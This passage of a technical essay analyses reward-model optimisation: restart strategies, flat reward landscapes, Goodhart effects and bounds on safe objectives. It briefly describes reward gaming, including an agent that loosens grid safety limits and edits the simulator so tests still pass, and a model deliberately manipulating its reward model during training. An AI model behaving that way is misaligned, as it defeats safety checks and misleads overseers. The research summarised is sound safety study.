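Restarting this local search adds little, because each restart discards thousands of improvements that the search then has to find again. With d = 10,000, the best of 1,000 separate passes is only about 59% above the mean. A second pass that continues from the end of the first reaches 85%, using two passes' worth of evaluations instead of 1,000.

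It is unclear how far this applies to reward models. The score of a whole answer may not behave like a sum over its sentences, and percentage differences are meaningless for scores without a fixed zero point. A searcher can still check how much the final scores vary. If 100 climbs all end within 0.1 points of each other, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the highest-scoring result to the lowest-scoring one only 52% of the time. A few more restarts are then unlikely to gain much, although a much better optimum with a small basin could still exist.

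### Do slopes lead towards high scores?

Climbing works only if a candidate's score helps predict which of its neighbours lead to better candidates. This fails on a plateau, where neighbours have the same score. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices and the score is 1 if all are correct and 0 otherwise. Almost every climb stops where it started, and the search becomes random guessing with extra evaluations.

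A deceptive slope is worse because it leads away from the best candidate. Suppose the score is the number of wrong choices among the 20, except that a fully correct candidate scores 21. Steepest ascent reaches the fully correct candidate only if it starts there or one choice away, which is true of 21 of the 1,048,576 possible starts. Every other climb ends at the candidate with all 20 choices wrong. Finding the best candidate with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 restarts. Each climb takes about 220 evaluations, so this method needs roughly ten times as many evaluations on average as drawing candidates at random.

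Aleti and colleagues explain that neighbours have similar scores in many practical problems because the score is often a sum of many terms, and a small change affects only a few of them. In a logic problem with 100 variables, where each condition involves three, changing one variable affects only about 3% of the conditions. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a reward model for text. Inserting "not" adds one token, but it can reverse the meaning of an answer and should then change its score considerably.

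### Keeping most of a good solution

Iterated local search avoids starting from scratch each time. In the version that Lourenço and colleagues describe, the search works as follows:

1. Climb from a starting point to a local optimum.
2. Perturb this optimum by changing several of its parts, usually at random.
3. Climb from the perturbed candidate to a local optimum.
4. Accept the new optimum if it passes a test, such as having a higher score, and otherwise return to the old one. Then go back to step 2.

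Perturbations can be too small or too large. In the row of twelve candidates, suppose each perturbation jumps two places left or right and the search accepts only higher scores. From the optimum at 8, the search either jumps to 6 and climbs to 4, or jumps to 10 and stays there. From the optimum at 4, it can jump only to 2 or 6, and both lead back to 4. Reaching candidate 10's basin from there takes a jump of at least five places. If the jumps are large enough to land anywhere, the method becomes random restart.

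Lourenço and colleagues compared the two methods on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each method ran for 120 seconds on the same kind of computer. In iterated local search, the perturbation cut the route into four pieces and reconnected them in a different order, a change the local search could not easily undo.

| Cities | Climbs, random restart | Climbs, iterated local search | Excess length, random restart | Excess length, iterated local search |
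|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,507 | 56,186 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,002 | 910 | 17,894 | 2.72% | 0.14% |
| 2,392 | 216 | 15,324 | 4.38% | 0.54% |
| 5,915 | 34 | 8,820 | 6.90% | 0.66% |

The excess is the average extra length compared with the best possible route. Part of iterated local search's advantage comes from speed, since a slightly altered good route needs only a short climb. With 5,915 cities, it completed about 260 times as many climbs as random restart. But speed alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With 1,002 cities, random restart made 910 attempts, and its result was still on average 2.72% longer than the best possible route.

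Lourenço and colleagues attribute much of the method's success on this problem to good solutions clustering together. The best routes share many connections, so a search that keeps most of a good route, rather than discarding it and restarting afresh, is likely to start its next climb near other good ones.

In other problems, such as assigning facilities to locations at the lowest cost (the quadratic assignment problem), good solutions can be far apart. On one benchmark with 30 facilities, random restart had an average score of 0.77, where lower is better. Iterated local search with small perturbations scored 2.51 when it accepted only improvements, and 0.0 when it instead started afresh after a long spell without improvement. Restarts were therefore more useful here after a long search than after every climb.

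Aleti and colleagues disagree, and recommend fresh random restarts as the default. They generated 14,000 landscapes on strings of 3 to 9 bits, with each landscape representing the changes that a perturbation of that size could make to a longer string. Half of the landscapes had random scores, and the other half were smooth, meaning that neighbours' scores differed by at most 1. If a search has reached the best setting of these bits, changing only them can't improve its score, so they calculated the probability that a climb would end at that setting. With 9 bits, the median probability was 0.01 on the random landscapes, but the probability was above 0.9 on every smooth one. They concluded that perturbing a local optimum rarely helps when neighbours have similar scores.

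This is weak evidence about large problems, because a smooth landscape with at most 512 candidates may have few inferior optima to escape from. Aleti and colleagues give the travelling salesman problem as an example in which neighbours have similar scores, and iterated local search clearly beat random restart on it. Which method suits a reward model depends on whether its high-scoring answers cluster. For example, correct proofs of a theorem might share most of their steps, while good poems on the same subject might share almost no lines.

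### Flat rewards and slow learning

When the search space is a language model's weights, progress can be very slow even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for policy gradient, the usual family of reinforcement-learning methods, which makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

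The cause is easiest to see in a simplified language model that has one adjustable number for each possible answer. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the number for answer y in proportion to

p(y) × (U(y) − average U),

where p(y) is the current probability of y and the average is over the answers that the model currently writes. If all the likely answers score about the same, the difference in brackets is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely answer may score much higher, but then p(y) is tiny. An answer with a probability of one in a million that scores 5 points above average gets a push of only 0.000005.

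Razin and colleagues proved a related result for language models in general. Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over the answers that the current model writes to a prompt. They showed that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to improvement in the true value as well as in the reward model's score. It assumes very small steps and exact gradients, and its constant depends on the model, the length of its answers and the KL penalty. The bound gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

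A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. One reward model could rank every answer correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write, which would make learning extremely slow. Another could score one good answer much higher than the rest and rank almost everything else wrongly. Learning would then be fast if the language model already wrote the good answer reasonably often. Razin and colleagues proved that such pairs of reward models exist, although their proof assumes the simplified language model with a separate number for each answer.

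They also tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They used ArmoRM's preferences to train five reward models on different mixtures of answers, some written by Pythia and the rest from the public data set UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

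| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The gold score rose much more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate models, even though the squeezed model ranked every pair correctly. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, the rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted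 the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with progress. Longer training also reduced the benefit of high variance, because the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher gold score.

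Slow progress of this kind can look like a local optimum, because the score barely changes in either case. At a local optimum no small change improves the score, while on a nearly flat slope some small changes still improve it slightly. In the simplified language model, the push is zero for every answer only if all answers have the same score. This model therefore has no inferior local optima, although training can still take arbitrarily long. In a real language model all answers share the same weights, so this argument doesn't rule out true local optima.

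Restarting from the same pretrained weights doesn't help if the reward landscape is nearly flat there, because the new run starts with the same small gradient. Using a reward model that spreads the scores of likely answers further apart does help. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it only compares scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

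### What surrounds pretrained weights?

Whether random search over weights can work depends on how many good settings lie near the pretrained ones. Gan and Isola (2026) measured this in *Neural Thickets* by making small random changes to all of a language model's weights and testing each altered copy. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the share of altered copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

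The 64% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of the copies would match or beat the original by chance if the changes only moved accuracy up or down at random. Stricter thresholds give stronger evidence. The share of copies that beat the original by at least 5 percentage points also rose with model size.

Gan and Isola say that good settings are so rare in small models that random guessing fails, like a search for a needle in a haystack. They say that large models sit in a "thicket" of good settings, each suited to different tasks. They reproduced both situations with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before any training, random changes to its weights were useless. After training on several types of curve, some changes produced good predictions for a straight line. When they trained the network only on straight lines, its predictions were already nearly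 perfect and no change could improve them much, which they call a plateau.

They then turned the idea into a training method. It tests up to 5,000 altered copies of the model on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this reached 86.7% on GSM8K. But 19.0 percentage points of that came from problems the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

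Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced large gains but doubted that good nearby weights were the cause. They left the weights alone and gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. This raised the accuracy of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the competition problems in MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Altering the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of copies. With 5,000 copies each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. On Countdown, sampling 50 answers from the unaltered OLMo 3 and taking a vote reached 92.1%, compared with 91.7% from altered weights.

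These results suggest that varied answers, selection and voting can produce most of the gains without special structure in the weights. They do not refute Gan and Isola's measurements of individual copies, and Dufour and colleagues say that useful nearby weights may still exist. A high share of good copies would also be unsurprising if small changes to the weights mostly shift the model's preferences between tokens. Dufour and colleagues found support for this in OLMo 3, where a linear approximation of those shifts reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token.

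*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) links the success of random guessing more directly to the size of the target. It measures the region of model states that produces each behaviour as a share of a grid. In the eight models where random changes to the weights found any specialist, 12 of the 72 combinations of model and behaviour had specialists, and their regions covered between 39% and 85% of the grid. A combination with a specialist had a larger region than one without in 82% of comparisons. The search found no specialist in any model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, which were French, pirate and grumpy critic. As with basin mass, random search finds targets that occupy a large part of the space.

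All three studies of altered weights measured how well models performed tasks or behaviours, rather than the scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons. Razin and colleagues used such reward models but measured the variance of scores, not the number or size of basins. None of this work directly measures how rugged a learned reward model's landscape is, or how likely a climb is to reach its best optima.

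A rough measure of ruggedness would take fairly little computation. Aleti and colleagues describe a standard method that follows a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and compares the changes in score with the spread of scores across the whole space. For text, this would mean making repeated random edits and scoring each version. Measuring basin sizes would take far more computation, because it requires complete climbs, each of which can take millions of evaluations for text.

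## Why can a higher score mean a worse output?

A search that finds the highest score can still return a bad output, such as candidate 10 in the row of twelve. How bad the output can be depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes. The damage is limited if the model's errors are small for every candidate, but it may not be if they are small only on average.

### Small everywhere or small on average

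Suppose U differs from V by at most e for every candidate. In the three-part split of the loss, the reward model then underscores the best candidate by at most e and overscores the returned one by at most e. The search gap is at most the shortfall s, which is how far the returned candidate's score falls below the highest score of all. Adding the three parts gives

V(x*) − V(x′) ≤ 2e + s.

A search that finds the highest-scoring output has s = 0, so it loses at most 2e, and it can lose nearly that much. Suppose the best output is worth 2 but scores 1, and a worthless output scores slightly more than 1. Then e is about 1, and maximising U selects the worthless output, which loses 2.

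Comparisons leave a constant in U undetermined, so the range of the errors matters more than their size. In the row, U − V ranges from 0 to 13, so a search that maximises U could lose at most 13, and it loses 10. Without candidate 10, the errors would range only from 0 to 2, and the search could lose at most 2.

Training doesn't provide a bound of this kind, because the training loss is an average. Suppose a reward model scores a million equally likely candidates perfectly, except for one terrible candidate that it scores 100 points too high, enough to rank it first. The average error is 0.0001 points. A test on 10,000 random candidates would miss the mistake 99% of the time. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws would sample the terrible candidate only 0.1% of the time, but an exhaustive search would always return it.

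The average error limits the worst error only weakly. If the training distribution produces a candidate with probability p, the error on that candidate can be as large as the average error divided by p. To guarantee that no error exceeds 1 point, the average error must be no larger than the probability of the rarest candidate. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so the average error would have to be at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which is far too small for any test to confirm.

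### Selecting for lucky errors

Choosing the highest score partly means choosing a large positive error, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose the true value V and the error X = U − V are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so its score is about 4.6. On average, half of that score comes from V and half from X, so the true value is about 2.3.

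The score is therefore twice as high as it should be, but the output is still much better than a random draw, which has an average true value of 0. Choosing by V itself would have given a true value of 3.24. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

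More searching always helps in this example. The best of a million draws has a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. However, the score becomes less able to distinguish between good outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the correlation between U and V among the selected candidates tends to zero as selection becomes stricter, although very slowly. Here it is 0.71 across all candidates and about 0.25 among the top 0.1% by score. Someone who looked only at those top candidates might conclude that the reward model was nearly useless, even though it had picked out an excellent group.

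Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this situation benign. They show that it doesn't depend on independence. If V and X are jointly normal with mean 0, variances a and b and covariance c, candidates scoring above a high cutoff m have an average true value of about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Their result requires a > b (true values vary more than errors do), which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that condition, selection can do harm. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and the best of 1,000 draws has a score of 4.6 and a true value of about −1.1. In this example, U and V are negatively correlated across the whole population, so even the mildest selection does harm, and a routine accuracy test would reveal the problem. The average of V is a straight-line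 function of U in the normal case, so more selection can't help at first and hurt later.

### Heavy tails

The outcome can be very different if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The table below compares three error distributions, with V normal and independent of the error in each case. The exponential error has a mean of 1. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

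| Error distribution | Correlation of U and V | Average V, top 10% by score | Average V, top 0.1% | Average V, top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.71 | 1.24 | 2.38 | 3.50 |
| Exponential | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Power law | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The reward model with power-law errors has the highest overall correlation with true value and does best under mild selection, but it is almost worthless under strict selection. Someone who chose a reward model using an ordinary accuracy test would therefore pick the one that fails worst under strict selection.

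Whether high-scoring outputs are good depends on how much an output's quality, V, improves its chance of passing the cutoff. With power-law errors, the cutoff for the top one in a million is about 100. Raising V from 0 to 2 lowers the error needed to pass from 100 to 98, which makes passing only 6% more likely. The candidates that pass are therefore ordinary outputs with enormous errors. With normal errors, the cutoff is about 6.7, and the same rise in V makes passing more than 100,000 times as likely.

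Exponential errors fall between these cases. Each extra point of true value multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor however high the cutoff is, so the benefit of selection levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the mean error is 1, the average true value settles at 0.58, compared with 0.5 without selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the power-law result. It has four conditions:

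- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that as x grows, the probability that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the probability that a single error exceeds x.
- For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

The average of V among candidates with U ≥ t then tends to the overall average of V as t grows. The third condition implies that a very large sum of errors almost always comes from one huge error, and the fourth implies that extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. Scores grow without limit, but the outputs end up no better on average than unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of V instead grows without limit if the error X is independent of V, the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound. Normal errors meet the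 condition on the ratio, but exponential ones do not.

A KL penalty does not rule out this kind of failure. Suppose the starting model writes an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t³, so a score above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises that probability to 1 in 100,000, the average score rises by more than 10 points, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003. The other 99.999% of answers stay as they were, so the true value barely changes on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores there is always a model with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, though they don't prove that training would find it.

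They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. Scores over a finite set of texts always have a maximum, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a heavy-tailed distribution could still describe them well over the range that matters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only sequences with modest scores, which the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write.

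This is evidence against heavy-tailed errors in two models from 2023 or 2024, but it isn't conclusive, because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail and the search covered a tiny part of the space.

### When errors depend on quality

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually fell as they optimised harder. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, selection would have kept helping. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score probably fell because real errors depend on quality, although they can't rule out heavier tails in Gao and colleagues' reward models.

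Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is standard normal and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and none of its errors has a heavy tail. But at a very high cutoff, nearly all the candidates that pass are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the candidates that pass tends to 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their main point that the average no longer grows without limit still holds.

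Strict selection becomes harmful when the errors are confined to bad outputs. Suppose the reward model makes the same normally distributed errors only when V is below −1, and scores everything else perfectly. The overall correlation between U and V is 0.78. About 3% of candidates score above 2, and their average true value is about 1.5. About 0.06% score above 4, and their average true value is about −1, which is worse than the average of a random draw. Nearly all the outputs in this smaller group are bad outputs that the reward model overrated, because outputs with a true value above 4 are even rarer than errors large enough to lift a bad output above 4.

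Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a more extreme case, in which the errors have heavy tails and large errors tend to accompany low true values. True values average 1 before selection. As the cutoff rises, the average among the selected outputs falls towards 0, the lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. If the probability of an error above x falls like 1/x, the average true value at a cutoff of 100 is about 0.01. If it falls like 1/x², the average is about 0.0001. The tail of the errors is therefore not enough to predict the result of a search, because which outputs receive the large errors can matter just as much.

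### Errors where there was little training data

Errors cluster on bad outputs partly because training data are scarce there. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises joint work on when low training error guarantees a good result. The work measures results by regret, which is how far the optimised system falls short of the best possible true value, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible values. Regret therefore ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

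The definition of a safe data distribution uses two tolerances, one for the reward model's average error and one for regret. A distribution is safe if every reward model within the error tolerance leads to acceptable regret once a system has maximised it. A single reward model within the error tolerance that leads to too much regret makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

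Any distribution that gives every possible output some probability is safe if the error tolerance is small enough. The tolerance that guarantees safety shrinks with the probability of the rarest output, for the same reason as in the earlier calculation with 10⁴⁷⁰ texts. Lukas considers this tolerance infeasibly small for realistic systems.

For a fixed tolerance, the distribution is unsafe if some bad behaviour is rare enough in the data. A reward model can then be almost perfect everywhere else and give that behaviour a very high score, with hardly any effect on its average error. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may include many harmful answers in plain English, but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. If the reward model scores the emoji version highly, the chatbot can learn to give harmful answers in that style.

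Collecting more data on the emoji style would fix that example, but there may be many others. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful styles that don't overlap. Whatever the training distribution is, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of it. If the error tolerance permits a large mistake on 0.1% of the data, a reward model trained on any distribution could meet the tolerance and still badly misjudge one of these styles.

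The researchers proved a similar result for training on human comparisons with a KL penalty. It applies if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. The penalty makes rare answers only slightly harder to reach. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion needs to score only about 10 points more than the rest to make up half of the optimised model's answers. If both answers in each training comparison come from the starting model, this answer appears in about two comparisons in a billion, so scoring it that much too high adds only about 0.00000002 to the average training loss. Making the answer a billion times rarer raises the required gap to about 21 points, but makes the error's effect on the loss about 500 million times smaller.

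These theorems show that low training error isn't enough to prove safety, but not that trained networks usually make such mistakes. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. For example, a network trained on harmful answers in English might well recognise the same answers with emojis in them, which the theorems don't account for. Lukas describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

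In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, these are extremal failures, in which selection moves into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. In the example with errors only below −1, true value also falls, even though no region is unfamiliar, so a fall in true value alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it.

### Changing the sign without changing the quality

Some failures arise because the search changes a feature that was correlated with quality. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, and the reward model learns to reward length. Choosing longer answers from an existing set then favours informative ones to some extent. But a search that edits an answer can add padding, which raises the score without making the answer more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues, who discuss the length example, expected causal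 Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

The choice of search method affects which flaws in the reward model can be exploited. For example, a search that inserts words can exploit a reward for padding even if the generator never pads its answers, which best-of-n can't do.

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category is adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different goals exploits the measure. An example is a student who learns what an examiner rewards and writes that instead of learning the subject. A language model would fit this category if it deliberately manipulated its reward model during training. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the four kinds often occur together, so the categories are more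 useful for listing possible causes of a failure than for assigning it to one.

### How much must a safe objective specify?

The results so far show that a bad output can score highly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to prevent this when an agent is extremely capable. The agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and maximises the expected score. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

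Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two reference points. The contemporary value is the best average result available from a course of action chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. They picture a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The primordial value is the average result when a fully capable agent maximises an objective chosen without that knowledge. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold τ between the two values.

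True values lie between −1 and 1, and the primordial value is assumed not to be negative. Let ω be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it, and choose τ between ω and the contemporary value. Let α be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments that the designer thinks possible. The theorem states that if the agent's average performance is at least τ, the objective must contain at least

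(1/α) × [τ log₂(τ/ω) + (1 − τ) log₂((1 − τ)/(1 − ω))]

bits of information about people's preferences. It assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that people's preferences are independent of what the agent can bring about.

With τ = 0.5 and ω = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If the outcome most likely to be attainable has a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is about 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two given answers conveys at most 1 bit, so if comparisons were the only source of information, M would have to be at least 4 billion.

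The factor 1/α arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The agent goes down the objective's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can attain. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the agent passes about a billion of them first. The designer can't predict where it will stop, so the objective has to fill all those places mostly with good outcomes.

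Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and success in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both actions, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out one by one. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

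### When is a bad result catastrophic?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a later paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), defines catastrophe differently. In an early version of their earlier paper, they used a reference point based on an agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They say this is problematic because the reference point depends on what such an agent would achieve in a particular environment.

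The newer definition starts from the baseline value B, the average result if nobody deploys the agent. It compares this with the orthogonal value O, the average result of a sequence of events that is independent of people's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A performance level is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if it is no higher than

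ηO + (1 − η)B.

At η = 0 this includes anything no better than the baseline, and at η = 1 the agent has destroyed the baseline's whole advantage over the orthogonal value. The scale distinguishes a robot that knocks over a vase from one that ruins everything people have built, although both make things worse.

One example is an invented world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares, where people gradually move towards a square they like. Its baseline value is about 7.8 and its orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic because it has undone half of the benefit.

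In a richer example, Marklund and colleagues consider a player who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A very short Python program can describe a world in which every block is random. That world would almost certainly contain no city, but it would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player particularly hates. The orthogonal value is therefore terrible but not the worst possible. This matches the concern that an agent might destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else. The definition depends on the choice of programming language, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the simplest world is also the best. The definition also measures only how bad a result is, and doesn't predict how often such results will occur.

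### Which assumptions could a critic reject?

For the searches discussed here, the most important limit on the information theorem is that it requires even the most attainable outcome to have a low probability of being available. A language model can write any text, so if the outcomes are its answers, every outcome is attainable, α is 1, and the number of bits needed in the example above falls from 4 billion to 4. The theorem therefore adds little for a chatbot judged only on its text. It applies more naturally to an agent judged on long sequences of events in a world that the designer can't fully predict.

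The theorem also assumes that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise from one output to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, with α becoming the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that generalising may not reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes are often attainable in the same circumstances. But if one broad group is almost always attainable, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps running much as it does today, the bound again drops to about 4 bits. The size of the bound therefore depends on which possible futures people value equally.

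A critic could also argue that preferences depend on what is attainable. The later paper notes that people want oxygen, which is plentiful on Earth, because they evolved there, and that they have already shaped the world to their liking. The present state of the world therefore contains information about what people want, and an objective that rewards staying close to it could use that information without listing billions of good outcomes. Text also contains information about preferences. A reward model built from a pretrained language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it may contain far more of this information than the comparisons alone provide.

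Developers can also collect new feedback as the agent acts, instead of keeping the objective fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest this, and their theorem doesn't cover that case.

Few real searches maximise the score exactly. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, some objective containing no more information than that raises average performance above the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough, meaning with a strong enough KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed courses of action. The proof assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and courses of action, and that the best uninformed courses of action sometimes differ in their results. It shows only that a suitable strength of optimisation exists for a suitably chosen objective, so developers can't use it to work out how strongly to optimise an existing reward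 model.

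## How can one tell search failure from reward-model failure?

When a search returns a poor answer x′, a developer who knows a better answer y can find a cause by scoring both with the reward model U. If U(y) > U(x′), the search failed, because it missed a higher-scoring answer. If U(y) ≤ U(x′), the reward model failed, because it did not score the better answer higher. Ng (2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. His example is a speech recogniser that writes "I love robots" when someone says "I love machine learning". If the correct sentence has the higher score, the developer should work on the search, and otherwise on the scoring function.

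The known answer only has to be better than the one the search found. Ng also describes a computer that learns to land a helicopter by reinforcement learning but lands less smoothly than a human pilot. Comparing the rewards of the two landings is enough, even if the pilot's isn't perfect. If the training includes a KL penalty, the comparison should include it too. Otherwise the test may wrongly indicate a search failure when the search misses a high-scoring model that the penalty had ruled out.

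Suppose the known better answer in the row of twelve candidates is candidate 4, which scores 6. The test shows a search failure if the search returns candidate 8, which scores 4, and a reward-model failure if it returns candidate 10, which scores 9.

Like the search gap, the test can miss a search failure, depending on which better answer the developer knows. Candidate 3 is also truly better than candidate 8, but both score 4, so someone who knew only candidate 3 would blame the reward model. The test proves that the search failed if the better answer has a higher score, but the search may also have failed if the score is lower.

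Ng recommends applying the test to many errors and counting how many come from each cause. If the scoring function causes 95% of them, he says, even a perfect search would remove only about 5%. It might remove fewer, because a stronger search may return something other than the known better answer, as when more restarts replace candidate 8 with candidate 10.

### Where does the better answer come from?

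*Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2004) points out that the only way to show that a search missed the highest score is to produce an output that scores higher. If the search returns its highest-scoring result, that output has to come from elsewhere, such as a human expert, another system or a much longer search. A better answer among the discarded outputs can't score higher than the returned one, so comparing their scores would always point to reward-model failure.

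Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, tested for search failure by using a weaker translation system to score a stronger system's translations. Each system produced 50 translations of a sentence by beam search, which writes from left to right and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring beginnings at each step. If the weaker system gave any of the stronger system's 50 translations a higher score than its own choice, its search had missed that translation.

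Niehues and colleagues found search errors in only 2.5% of sentences when they translated German telephone conversations into English. They also kept the list of translations fixed and changed the scorer. Choosing from its own list, the weaker system achieved 34.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The stronger system achieved 38.4 when choosing from the same list, so the weaker system had found better translations but ranked them too low. The researchers concluded that search errors were rare and that better models would help more than better search.

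The scorer comparison is good evidence of a scoring problem, but 2.5% is only a lower bound on search errors, because a missed translation could count as one only if the stronger system had listed it.

### What to check when no better answer is known

One option is to compare the scores that independent restarts reach. If one restart ends at 4 and another at 9, the first has missed a higher score, and a single run of this search is unreliable. If all the restarts end at about the same score, further searching is less likely to raise it. But this agreement is weak evidence that the search has succeeded, because the restarts may all have missed a higher optimum with a small basin.

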